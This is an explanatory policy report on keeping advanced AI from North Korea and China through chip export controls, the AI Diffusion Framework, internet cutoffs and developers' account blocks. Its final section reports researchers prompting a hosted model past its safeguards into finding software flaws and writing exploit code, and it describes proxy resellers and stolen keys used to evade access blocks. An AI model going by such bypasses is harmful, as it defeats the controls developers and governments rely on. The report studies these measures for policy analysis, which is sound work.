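# Denying Advanced AI to Particular States: Internet Cutoffs and Hardware Bans on North Korea and China

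## How a state gets advanced AI, and what it would mean to deny it

Governments and companies sometimes try to keep the most capable artificial intelligence out of a particular country. They can refuse it online services, cut its internet links, or stop computing hardware from reaching it. That country is the target state, and denial is anything outsiders do to prevent, delay or reduce its access to AI, or to make that access more expensive. The United States has done most of this so far, mainly through export controls, which are laws that ban the sale of listed goods, software or services to listed places or persons, or require a license for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls at the Commerce Department, has unevenly but steadily widened its restrictions on advanced chips since October 2022, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule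 Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client note.

China has been the main target, and it has its own chip factories and strong AI developers. North Korea, by contrast, is small, poor and already under United Nations sanctions. A measure that works against one may do little to the other. Understanding why requires knowing what a state needs to obtain advanced AI.

### Training, inference, weights and compute

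A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. A developer trains the model by running enormous quantities of data through specialised chips for weeks or months and adjusting the weights along the way. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. *AI is for Allies* (Hochberg and Gomez, 2024) compares training to developing software and inference to putting that software in front of users. It points out that demand for training hardware grows with the number of organisations that build models, while demand for inference hardware grows with the number of people who use them. Once training ends, the weights are a file, and anyone who has that file and enough hardware can run the model.

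Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. It can be measured in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the training of GPT-4 and its rivals of that generation at about 10²⁵ operations. Compute can also be measured in chips. Because chips differ, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a widely used AI processor first sold in 2022) that would supply the same compute.

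US regulators give each chip a score for total processing performance, which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Nvidia's later B200 performs about 2,250 trillion, so it scores about 36,000 and counts as roughly 2.3 H100s. The score leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, so two stockpiles that count as the same number of H100s can perform quite differently.

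### Five routes

The easiest way for a state to get access to advanced AI is to use a hosted model, which runs on its developer's servers and is used over the internet. The user needs an account, a way to pay and a connection. The developer keeps the weights and can close the account, but a customer can save the model's outputs in bulk and train another model on them, a practice called distillation. Hochberg and Gomez want to ban hosted access partly to prevent this.

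A state can also run a model's weights itself. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (these are called open-weight models), and a spy or hacker can copy weights that developers keep private. Nobody can recall the weights once they have been copied, but the state still needs chips to run them.

A state can rent those chips abroad. Its engineers log in from their own country to hardware in a third country's data centre, so no chip crosses their border. This is called remote access, and it is already a large business. CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. A state can also import chips, either openly or by diversion, in which a buyer who is legally allowed to have the hardware passes it to one who is not.

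Making chips is by far the hardest route. It takes machines, materials, design software and years of practice. In December 2024, Hochberg and Gomez counted three companies in the world with factories that could produce modern AI processors: Intel, Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC.

| Route | Measures against it | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Using a hosted model | Refuse accounts to the target state's users and companies; cut the country's internet links | AI developers and their resellers; upstream providers, the larger networks through which a country reaches the rest of the internet |
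| Running copied or downloaded weights | License or ban the export and publication of weights; guard private weights against theft | Every developer, in any country, that could publish a strong model; the sites that host the files |
| Renting chips abroad | Require licences for data centres that serve the target state's companies; verify customers' identities | Data-centre operators and the governments of the countries where they build |
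| Importing chips | Export controls and embargoes; checks on buyers and cargo | Chip designers, distributors, shippers, transit countries and the target state's neighbours |
| Making chips | Withhold machines, materials, design software, spare parts and contract manufacturing | A handful of suppliers and their governments, including those of the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea |

The number of parties that must cooperate depends heavily on what is being denied. A few firms in a few friendly countries can withhold the best chipmaking machines, but keeping model weights off the internet requires every capable developer, including those in China, to refrain from publishing them.

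A state has advanced AI if it can access a hosted model, or if it has both weights and chips. It can download, steal or train the weights, and it can rent, import or make the chips. To shut it out completely, outsiders must block its access to hosted models and also deny it either all useful weights or all adequate hardware. Because a single leak can make a model's weights permanently available, denial depends mostly on restricting hardware.

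*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties from earlier policy literature that make hardware suited to control. Compute is detectable because training runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power. It is excludable because a government can restrict who buys advanced chips. It is also quantifiable because the number of operations gives a rough measure of what a model can do.

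### Whose border?

An "import ban" on North Korea is in practice a set of export bans. A country's own customs service enforces its import controls, and a state that wants the chips will let them in. Outsiders can refuse to sell or ship the chips, and they can search cargo before it arrives. For anything that travels overland, the ban depends heavily on officials on the Chinese and Russian sides of the border.

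To address this problem, US law restricts sales based on who owns the buyer as well as where the chip is going. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, describes a licence requirement dating from November 2023 that applies to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. An exporter therefore needs a licence to sell a covered chip to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore, even if the chip would never leave Singapore. To apply the rule, though, the exporter still has to know who owns the buyer.

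### Four grades of success

Whether a measure "works" depends on what one asks of it. There are at least four things it might achieve:

- Prevention: the target state never gets the capability.
- Delay: it gets the capability, but later than it otherwise would.
- Higher cost: it gets the capability and pays more for it, in money, talent or political favours.
- A limit on scale: it gets the capability but can run only a little of it at a time.

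A measure can fail to prevent or delay a state's access to advanced AI and still limit the scale of its use. If a state steals a model's weights, prevention has failed for that model, and delay may have failed too. The state's use of the model is still limited, because each machine can serve only so many users at once. Suppose, for illustration, that one copy of the model runs on eight chips and serves a hundred people at a time. A state with 80 chips can then serve a thousand people, but to serve a million it needs 80,000 chips, which are much harder to smuggle than 80.

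Conversely, cutting off chip sales may cause a real delay now but push the target state to build an industry that later removes the limit on scale altogether. CSIS thinks that, in the medium to long term, forced self-reliance and state funding could bring Chinese chips nearly level with the best.

Which grade of denial matters depends on the harm one fears. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the US government's official reasons for controlling AI, which include advanced military and intelligence uses, offensive cyber operations, mass surveillance, and help for non-experts who want to build weapons of mass destruction. These uses need different amounts of compute. Surveillance of a whole population takes inference on a vast scale, so a cap on chips would constrain it. A weapons team that wants advice may need only one running copy of a good model, so a limit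 on scale offers very little protection. Only preventing access, or delaying it long enough for others to prepare, would help against that danger.

### The case for cutting countries off, and the doubts

Hochberg, a physicist, and Gomez, a computing executive, wrote *AI is for Allies* for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They argue that AI will transform warfare as nuclear weapons did, and that it is spreading faster. In their view, the United States and its partners for now have an effective monopoly on the best hardware, but once an adversary has a chip or a chipmaking tool, no outsider can control how it is used. They conclude that the West should cut off China, Russia, Iran and North Korea by every route at once.

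The proposals would bar those four countries from hosted models and from any model trained in the previous five years, and would forbid companies to publish such models openly. The hardware ban would cover anything on the market for less than ten years, because buyers can still connect older chips to work together effectively. Duties of at least five times the price would discourage them from doing this with hardware too old for the ban. A country that resold or rented hardware to any of the four would lose its own access, so countries could not remain neutral.

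As an alternative to denial, cloud companies propose letting adversaries rent chips in Western data centres, so that they come to depend on a service the West can switch off. Hochberg and Gomez reply that the Atoms for Peace programme shared nuclear technology with around 30 countries on similar hopes and left a lasting proliferation risk. The comparison seems to fit selling chips better than renting them out, because a reactor built abroad stays there, while the owner of a data centre can lock a tenant out. However, a tenant can train a model and take home the weights, which no one can switch off.

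They also don't make clear which grade of success they are promising. They predict that their measures would "fatally damage" China's emerging chip industry, but concede that the United States may be unable to stop China from building one, and say that China should then have to spend trillions of dollars on it. The claim about cost is much easier to defend than the prediction of fatal damage.

Sceptics doubt that the measures will work. Ansari argues that export controls rely on someone being able to check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, spot diversion through third countries, and stop a banned customer from renting equivalent compute or combining many weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. Banning Western companies from publishing weights also does not stop a Chinese company from publishing its own. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*,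 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, a week after Washington published its most ambitious plan to control the spread of AI, and American confidence fell. DeepSeek only partly supports the sceptics' case, though, because CSIS notes that it trained its models on Nvidia chips.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The plan was the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in office. It remains the most complete attempt to sort countries by how much AI they are allowed to have.

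Eighteen close allies and chipmaking partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips more or less freely. BIS would by default deny applications to export them to countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Nearly all other countries were in a middle tier, which ranged from India, Israel and Switzerland to Yemen. Some NATO members were annoyed that it also included Poland and the Baltic states.

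Each middle-tier country could receive 49,901 H100-equivalents in total through 2027. Orders of up to 1,699 needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. Companies could exceed the cap if they passed security checks and earned trusted status. Trusted companies from the top tier could build in the middle tier, but American ones had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any single middle-tier country. A trusted company from the middle tier could accumulate up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, chips under either kind of trusted status would not use up the host country's allocation, and companies with a parent in an embargoed country could not apply.

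The United States capped chip sales even to countries such as Switzerland in order to deny chips to China. CSIS reads the caps as an admission that Washington could not police every buyer, so it tried to leave fewer spare chips in circulation for anyone to divert. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives the history. Washington restricted sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly over diversion to China, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. Controls on one more set of countries would probably move it again, which a worldwide scheme was meant to prevent.

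The caps were also tighter than they looked, because the permitted amount of computing power stayed fixed while the leading developers' grew. CSIS calculated that 50,000 H100s were equivalent to about 13,200 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and would be equivalent to about 6,400 of the chips it expected by 2027 if performance kept doubling every 1.9 years. The caps were designed to limit scale, and CSIS described their aim as keeping the middle tier at least a generation behind.

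BIS created a new licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted published weights. CSIS saw a perverse incentive in this exemption, because a developer in the middle tier could escape the control by giving its model away to everybody, including embargoed countries. It worried more about the political reaction, since countries that had accepted controls aimed at China might resent being rationed themselves and build on Chinese open-weight models or their own chips. According to the United States Studies Centre, other critics complained of vague language and limited enforceability.

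The Trump administration dropped the scheme on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so nobody found out who was right. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave as reasons the burden on American companies and the insult to dozens of countries "downgraded" to second-tier status, and promised a replacement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still law a year later, though officials had orders not to enforce it. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved some chip sales to China, up to the class of Nvidia's H200, from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. In March the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval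 for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

BIS formally repealed most of the framework, including the control on weights, only on 19 November 2026. The same rule introduced licences for data centres abroad that provide significant compute to companies from embargoed countries. BIS (2026) said this brought remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments. The rule also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the grounds that buyers there might divert them. The Carnegie Endowment had warned eighteen months earlier that smuggling might move to Latin America once it was forced out of Southeast Asia.

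## Cutting a country's internet links

Of the five routes to advanced AI, hosted models and chips rented abroad both run over the internet, and so do most downloads of model weights. Disconnecting a target state would narrow all three routes at once, without anyone having to police each AI company or data centre. North Korea should be the easiest country to disconnect, because its network is tiny and depends on two foreign companies.

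### How traffic finds its way to a country

A computer needs a numeric address to exchange traffic over the internet. Regional registries hand out these addresses in blocks, and APNIC is the registry for Asia and the Pacific. North Korea has 1,024 addresses for about 25 million people, as Aben noted in *The Internet in North Korea* (2015). The number of users can be higher than that because many people can share one address.

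Other networks also have to know where to send traffic for those addresses. They learn this from route announcements, which routers exchange through the Border Gateway Protocol, the internet's system for sharing routes. For North Korea it works roughly like this:

1. Star Joint Venture, the country's only internet provider, announces that it can deliver traffic to four blocks of 256 addresses each. Other networks know Star by its number, AS131279.
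2. Star's upstream provider, such as China Unicom, adds itself to the path and passes the announcement to the networks it connects with, which pass it on in turn.
3. Within minutes, networks around the world have a route that ends at Star.
4. When someone in Pyongyang opens a foreign website, their computer looks up the site's address in the domain name system, the internet's directory, and sends a request out through the upstream provider. The reply follows the announced route back.

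Without a route back, a user in Pyongyang can send requests but never gets an answer. Removing a country's route announcements therefore stops its people from using foreign services and foreigners from reading its websites. The traffic crosses the border on a fibre-optic cable or a satellite link.

### Ways to break the connection

The simplest method is for an upstream provider to stop serving the country, either by turning off the connection or by ignoring the country's routing announcements. This does no damage, and the provider can reverse it in minutes. But the traffic will move to any other provider still willing to carry it. In March 2022 Cogent and Lumen, two of the largest American carriers, stopped serving customers in Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia stayed online through other providers.

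Someone who doesn't control a provider can flood the link instead. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many machines send so much junk traffic that real traffic can't get through. Belson's *Shutdown season*, a survey of outages in the spring of 2025 by the network company Cloudflare, describes an attack on the Russian provider ASVT that reached 70 gigabits per second. ASVT's traffic fell almost to zero for about ten hours and stayed below normal for a week. An attacker doesn't need anyone's permission, but has to keep the flood going and can't easily spare an embassy or a hospital on the same link.

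Cutting a cable works only until someone repairs it. Belson also records that two cable breaks took the provider Digicel Haiti completely offline in May 2025, but it was back in under four hours. North Korea's land links run through China and Russia, so outsiders would have to sabotage them in one of those countries or in North Korea itself, and all three have nuclear weapons.

The remaining option is to take away the country's domain names or IP addresses. Deleting .kp, North Korea's domain, would make its own websites hard to find, but North Koreans could still look up foreign sites, including those of AI companies. Taking away its IP addresses might do more, depending on how carriers responded.

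An accident in March 2025 suggests what would happen if an internet registry withdrew North Korea's addresses. Registries let the holder of an address block publish a signed record of which network may announce it, and many carriers reject announcements that conflict with the record. Madory explains in *North Korea Downed by Faulty ROA* that the country's first such record contained an error that made its own routes look invalid. Verizon and several other big carriers soon dropped the routes, but three others never did. The error impaired North Korea's connection for more than 16 hours, until the country published corrected records. A deliberate withdrawal would probably have just as patchy an effect, because the Chinese and Russian providers could choose to keep carrying the traffic.

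### North Korea's two links

China Unicom, a Chinese state company, has connected Star to the rest of the world since 2010. It was Star's only upstream provider for most of the next seven years. CircleID's *Russia Appears to Have Begun Providing an Internet Connection to North Korea* reports one exception, some use of an Intelsat satellite link between 2012 and 2013.

A second provider, TransTeleCom, appeared on 1 October 2017. It is a subsidiary of Russia's railway operator and lays fibre-optic cable along the railway's tracks. According to 38 North's *Russia Provides New Internet Connection to North Korea*, the cable presumably crosses the Friendship Bridge, a railway bridge over the Tumen River. A study by the security company Recorded Future, described by Firstpost, found that by 2020 North Korea's internet use had grown by around 300 percent in three years and nearly half its traffic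 went through Russia.

A security executive quoted in Daily Sabah's *Russian company provides 2nd web connection to North Korea* (2017) said the Russian link made it much harder to disconnect the country. That seems right, in the sense that no single company can now do it. However, the two links back each other up less well than one might expect. In 2025 Madory found that the world reached one of North Korea's address blocks only through China and another only through Russia. If one link fails, the addresses behind it go dark unless Star's engineers announce them through the other. NK News' *North Korea could cut itself off from global internet* describes an episode in which the country's websites vanished after it lost its Russian routes, though the Chinese ones stayed up. (A researcher who monitors the network thought a power shortage was the likelier cause.)

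### The outages so far

All of North Korea lost internet access on 22 December 2014, weeks after hackers broke into Sony Pictures and days after Washington blamed the country for the attack. The outage lasted 9 hours and 31 minutes according to Dyn, a company that monitored internet routes, and 9 hours and 50 minutes according to Cloudflare. Neither company could say what had caused it. In the Los Angeles Times' *North Korea back online* (2014), Cloudflare's co-founder suggested that either Pyongyang or China might have cut the connection. Business Insider quotes Dyn as saying that the pattern was consistent with an outside attack on a fragile network, but also with ordinary power problems.

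Five days later North Korea's internet went down again, for more than five hours according to CircleID's *Watching North Korea's Internet Connectivity Go Up and Down Via Twitter* (2014). This time the mobile data network also failed. Pyongyang had already blamed Washington for the first outage, according to *N. Korea suffers another Internet shutdown* (2014), but nobody has established who or what caused either outage.

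There is much better evidence of a government attack in 2017. US Cyber Command, the American military's cyber force, flooded the servers of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, a North Korean spy agency that employs hackers, with traffic. The attack lasted from roughly 22 to 30 September, according to SecurityWeek. American officials said that the effects were temporary and not destructive, according to Benton Institute's *President Trump signed presidential directive ordering actions to pressure North Korea*, though some of the hackers complained that they couldn't get on with their work. Borghard's *Lost in Cyber Translation?* treats the attack and the press leak about it as a case of signalling and coercion, and this may be a better way to judge the attack than by the work it interrupted.

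The Russian link went live the day after the attack ended. North Korea Tech's *North Korea gets a new Internet link from Russia* read this as a reaction both to the attack and to the growing risk of losing the Chinese link. The risk of losing the Chinese link is the more convincing explanation. Trend Micro's *Russian Infrastructure Plays Crucial Role in North Korean Cybercrime Operations* lists a block of TransTeleCom addresses named KPOST-NET2 and registered on 12 September, ten days before the attack apparently began. If "KPOST" means North Korea's post and telecommunications company, work on the link was already under way before the attack.

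One person can carry out a flood on this scale. In January 2022, a day after a North Korean missile test, the country's routes disappeared and its websites were largely unreachable from 6 a.m. to noon, according to NK News' *DDOS attack cuts off North Korea’s internet after fifth missile test*. The attacker was Alejandro Caceres, a security entrepreneur working alone at home in Florida. He took the sites down intermittently and eventually kept them offline for more than a week, according to HITB's *A Vigilante Hacker Took Down North Korea’s Internet*.

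The causes of more recent outages are less clear. One in June 2025 lasted several hours and affected both the Chinese and Russian connections, so researchers suspected a fault inside the country (Asharq Al-Awsat, *North Korea Hit by Major Internet Outage, Likely Due to Internal Cause*). In October 2026, more than 40 official websites went down on and off over 32 hours. The monitoring company Kentik saw waves of traffic from countries including Vietnam and Venezuela and concluded that this was a flooding attack, but it couldn't identify the attacker from its data (Goh, 2026, *North Korean internet was hit by DDoS cyberattack, network monitoring firm says*). South Korean media also cited experts who suspected an unstable power supply.

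So outsiders can interrupt North Korea's connection with little effort. But none of these episodes came close to a lasting, complete cutoff, and even "offline" may overstate what happened. During one outage in August 2015, Aben found no routes to North Korea in the global routing tables, yet the country's name servers still seemed to answer 20 to 35 percent of test queries. Some nearby networks may have had a private path in, although Aben couldn't rule out that fake servers sent the answers.

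### Who could order a cutoff

A lasting cutoff would require China Unicom and TransTeleCom to stop carrying North Korea's traffic, which in practice means the Chinese and Russian governments would have to want it. There is little sign that they do. According to 38 North's *North Korea Briefing* (2026), North Korea was working to restore its ties with China and deepening its partnership with Russia in the second quarter of 2026.

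The United States and its allies could order their carriers to reject North Korea's routes. But North Koreans would still be able to reach China and Russia, and from a server in either country they could reach everywhere else. Trend Micro found North Korean hackers already working this way, connecting through Russian address ranges to dozens of rented servers around the world and using those to visit job sites and cryptocurrency services.

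A collective cutoff has a clear legal basis. Article 41 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council order measures short of armed force, including interruption of "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". The Charter dates from 1945, but "other means" easily covers the internet. The Council must first find a threat to the peace, and then needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from a permanent member. It has imposed sanctions on North Korea under Article 41 since 2006 but has never ordered countries to cut its internet links. China and Russia, the two governments that could cut North Korea's links themselves, are permanent members and can block such an order. They vetoed a further round of sanctions in May 2022.

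Ukraine tried to cut Russia off through the organisations that run the internet's shared systems. On 28 February 2022, four days after the invasion, it asked ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names and addresses, to revoke Russia's domains, including .ru, and to shut down the root servers in Russia, which hold the top level of the internet's directory. It also asked RIPE NCC, the registry for Europe and the Middle East, to withdraw Russian members' addresses.

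ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused two days later. He said that ICANN was neutral, had no authority to impose sanctions, and could not unilaterally take away a country's domain under policies agreed by the whole internet community. Nor could he have turned off the root servers, because independent organisations run them. He also argued that Russians needed the internet to get reliable information about the war. RIPE NCC refused as well. A worry about AI seems unlikely to persuade either body when an invasion on that scale did not. APNIC, the separate registry that covers North Korea, would face the same pressure to stay neutral.

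### What would North Korea lose?

Even if China and Russia agreed, and every route announcement from AS131279 stopped, many of the people whom outsiders most want to stop would barely be affected. Recorded Future's *North Korea's Ruling Elite Are Not Isolated* examined North Korean traffic from April to July 2017 and found almost no malicious activity coming from inside the country. It concluded that the state probably runs most of its cyber operations from abroad, and identified a large North Korean presence in India, Malaysia, Kenya and several other countries. Trend Micro later found signs of North Korean IT workers in China, Russia and Pakistan. Staff in those places use the local internet, and can use hosted models over it if they can get an account.

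North Koreans abroad would find it harder to report home, but not necessarily impossible. Recorded Future found that in 2017 the North Korean elite got online through Star's own addresses, a block of addresses that a Chinese company had assigned to the North Korean state telecoms company, and a block from a Russian satellite company. Removing Star's routes would not affect the other two.

Using a hosted model requires little bandwidth. A thousand words of English take up about 6 kilobytes, so even a satellite phone that carries 2.4 kilobits per second could deliver an answer of that length in about 20 seconds. Unlike thousands of people streaming video, a few specialists sending questions to a chatbot can use almost any connection, so a cutoff has to be nearly perfect to stop them.

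People can also move a model's weights without the internet. At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up about a terabyte, which fits on one portable drive. Downloading it at 100 megabits per second would take about 22 hours. A courier could download it in China and carry it into North Korea by train, so cutting the cable might delay the arrival of a new open-weight model by a few days.

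Once the file is in the country, the model can run without an outside connection. People can use it over a domestic network, and North Korea already has one, which it keeps separate from the internet. Belson reports that during the shutdowns Iran's government ordered in June 2025, users lost access to foreign sites but could still reach the country's domestic network, the National Information Network. An internet cutoff also doesn't affect whether North Korea has enough hardware to run a strong model.

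A cutoff would remove easy, routine access from inside the country. Engineers in Pyongyang could no longer use foreign models for everyday work or manage rented chips from their desks, and the state would have to post more people abroad and supervise them there. On the four grades of success, a cutoff would bring a higher cost, a short delay, and some limit on the scale of online use, but not prevention.

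### The price of doing it

The countries that imposed a cutoff would lose information. Recorded Future found that North Korean users had hidden or protected less than 1 percent of their online activity, so analysts could watch them look into foreign laboratories and begin mining Bitcoin on 17 May 2017, shortly after the WannaCry ransomware attack. Such traffic might also give early warning of an AI programme if, for example, someone started to download large models or rent servers. Rustici, of the security company Cybereason, argued that even the temporary flood of 2017 involved an enormous loss of intelligence capabilities. The Register's *Russian telco backs up North Korea's sole Internet link* (2017) points out that a full cutoff would also close a route that American hackers use to get into North Korean systems.

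A cutoff would do fairly little direct harm to North Korean civilians, but only because their government has already cut most of them off from the internet. According to 38 North, those with access are major universities, government departments, big companies, the military's cyber units, foreigners with smartphones and probably elite families. Students and scientists would lose access to foreign papers, and foreign residents would lose their main contact with home. Scholars abroad could no longer read North Korean state media online. The government might mind less than outsiders assume, since an expert who spoke to NK News thought that recent routing changes could be preparation for leaving the global internet altogether.

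In a country where ordinary people do use the internet, they are likely to suffer first and longest from a cutoff. During Iran's much longer blackout in 2026, which Kentik ranks among the largest that any government has ordered, the authorities restored limited access to a privileged few. A state cut off by outsiders would presumably ration any remaining connection in the same way, with its weapons and intelligence agencies among the first to get access.

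### Why China is different

North Korea's internet is much smaller than China's. In 2014, Dyn counted four networks in North Korea, 47 in Yemen and 5,030 in Taiwan, according to Business Insider. North Korea's four networks were its four address blocks. Mainland China has more than 300 million addresses and over a billion internet users.

China also doesn't depend on a foreign carrier for its internet access the way North Korea depends on China Unicom. Three state companies, China Telecom, China Unicom and China Mobile, carry most of its international traffic. They exchange traffic with the world's largest carriers and run their own equipment in data centres abroad. Undersea cables link China to Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Southeast Asia and the United States, and land cables cross into Russia, Central Asia and other neighbours.

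To disconnect China, the carriers and governments at the far end of all these links would have to act together and keep it up. Any neighbour that refused would become the way round. Russia almost certainly would refuse, and so might many countries that trade more with China than with the United States. The Security Council couldn't order them to comply, because China has a veto. (If a cutoff of China did somehow succeed, it would take North Korea's China Unicom link down with it.)

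A cutoff would also affect AI differently in China. The country has its own data centres and leading developers, and a large domestic internet that already works without many foreign services, so its people would go on using Chinese models much as before. Its developers would lose convenient access to foreign research, customers and model outputs. The most important loss for scale would be rented compute. A company such as ByteDance couldn't run its Malaysian data centres from China without a connection, although it could send engineers to work on site.

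To cut China's internet links, participating countries would have to give up everyday communication with one of their largest trading partners, including the orders, designs and payments their own manufacturers depend on. They would also lose sight of much of what Chinese AI developers were doing. If rented chips are the main concern, licensing the data centres that rent them out addresses the problem with far less disruption than disconnecting a billion people.

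## Refusing a country access to online AI models

A company that runs a hosted model can refuse to serve a target state without cutting the state's internet links. It doesn't need help from the Security Council or China Unicom, because the model runs on its own servers. But it has to know who its customers are, and it knows most of them only by an email address, a payment card and the requests they send.

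### How developers keep a country out

Developers first check where a request comes from. Each request carries an internet address, and registries publish which country holds each block of addresses, so a developer could reject everything from North Korea's 1,024 addresses with one rule. Developers can also check the country of the bank that issued a user's card. Some ask for identity documents too. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, can demand them when it sees signs that someone is reselling access or connecting from a country it doesn't serve, such as China, Russia or Iran. It bans accounts that fail the check, according to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its report on how people abuse its models.

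A location check doesn't stop a Chinese company from using a model through its office in Singapore. So since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused companies that are more than half owned by firms from countries it doesn't serve, wherever they operate. Like US chip controls based on ownership, this rule works only if someone identifies the owner.

Developers also monitor accounts after sign-up. They look for irregular patterns of activity and flag suspicious requests using classifiers, small AI models that sort requests. Anthropic tries to trace groups of suspicious accounts to a single organisation and ban them together, because a user who loses one account can open another.

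### Why the blocks leak

An internet address shows only the last machine a request passed through. Proxy services, also called "transfer stations", take requests from users in blocked countries and forward them through accounts that seem to belong somewhere else. Anthropic found that these services open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen bank cards. A willing helper in an allowed country, using their own identity documents and bank card, would be even harder to catch.

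Intermediaries also use access that someone else has paid for. Software connects to a hosted model with a key, which works like a password, and companies sometimes leave their keys in public code or phone apps by mistake. Thieves collect the keys and sell them to resellers. To the model's developer, the resulting traffic looks like a legitimate customer's. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys.

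A state that relies on resellers can usually get access, but it may get the wrong model and reveal its secrets. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Claude logins. Other resellers record their customers' conversations and sell them.

### The June 2026 order

In June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models unless it granted a licence. This is the closest thing so far to a test of denying access by nationality.

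Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June as two versions of the same system. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. The public could use Fable, which had strong safeguards against hacking. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable into identifying software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of what followed. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic said that the bypass was narrow and the flaws were minor.

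At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to give either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty*, a commentary by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that its other models would stay available.

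Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a company privately, and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a BIS rule against exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to a Reuters report on the letter carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never before used the power to impose interim controls.

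A nationality rule was a strange way to keep the models from Chinese and Russian intelligence, if that was the aim. Anthropic already refused to serve China and Russia, so anyone using Fable there had presumably lied about their location and could lie about their nationality too. A nationality check would reliably exclude only foreigners who answer truthfully. One company that lost access, Legion LegalTech, was American but employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted in Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), pointed out that the same government wanted to sell advanced chips to China while banning Britain from the best American models.

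The order also probably withheld little of the ability that had alarmed officials. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. Officials could still reasonably worry that one successful bypass meant others would follow, and that a later one might unlock more of what Mythos could do.

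Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions could use the model again. Fable remained unavailable, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. This rule was much more workable because a developer can check requests against a list of 100 customers far more easily than it can check the passports of the hundreds of millions of people to whom Anthropic said it had deployed Fable.

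On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. None of these commitments required Anthropic to check anyone's nationality. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke the commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also rejects more harmless coding requests. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

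### Is using a model an export?

Lawyers' criticism of the order was mostly about what, if anything, Anthropic was exporting. US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Rozenshtein thinks this rule fits model weights best, since the weights are the technology itself. But people who use a hosted model never receive its weights. A control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company might need some of them to fix the safeguards.

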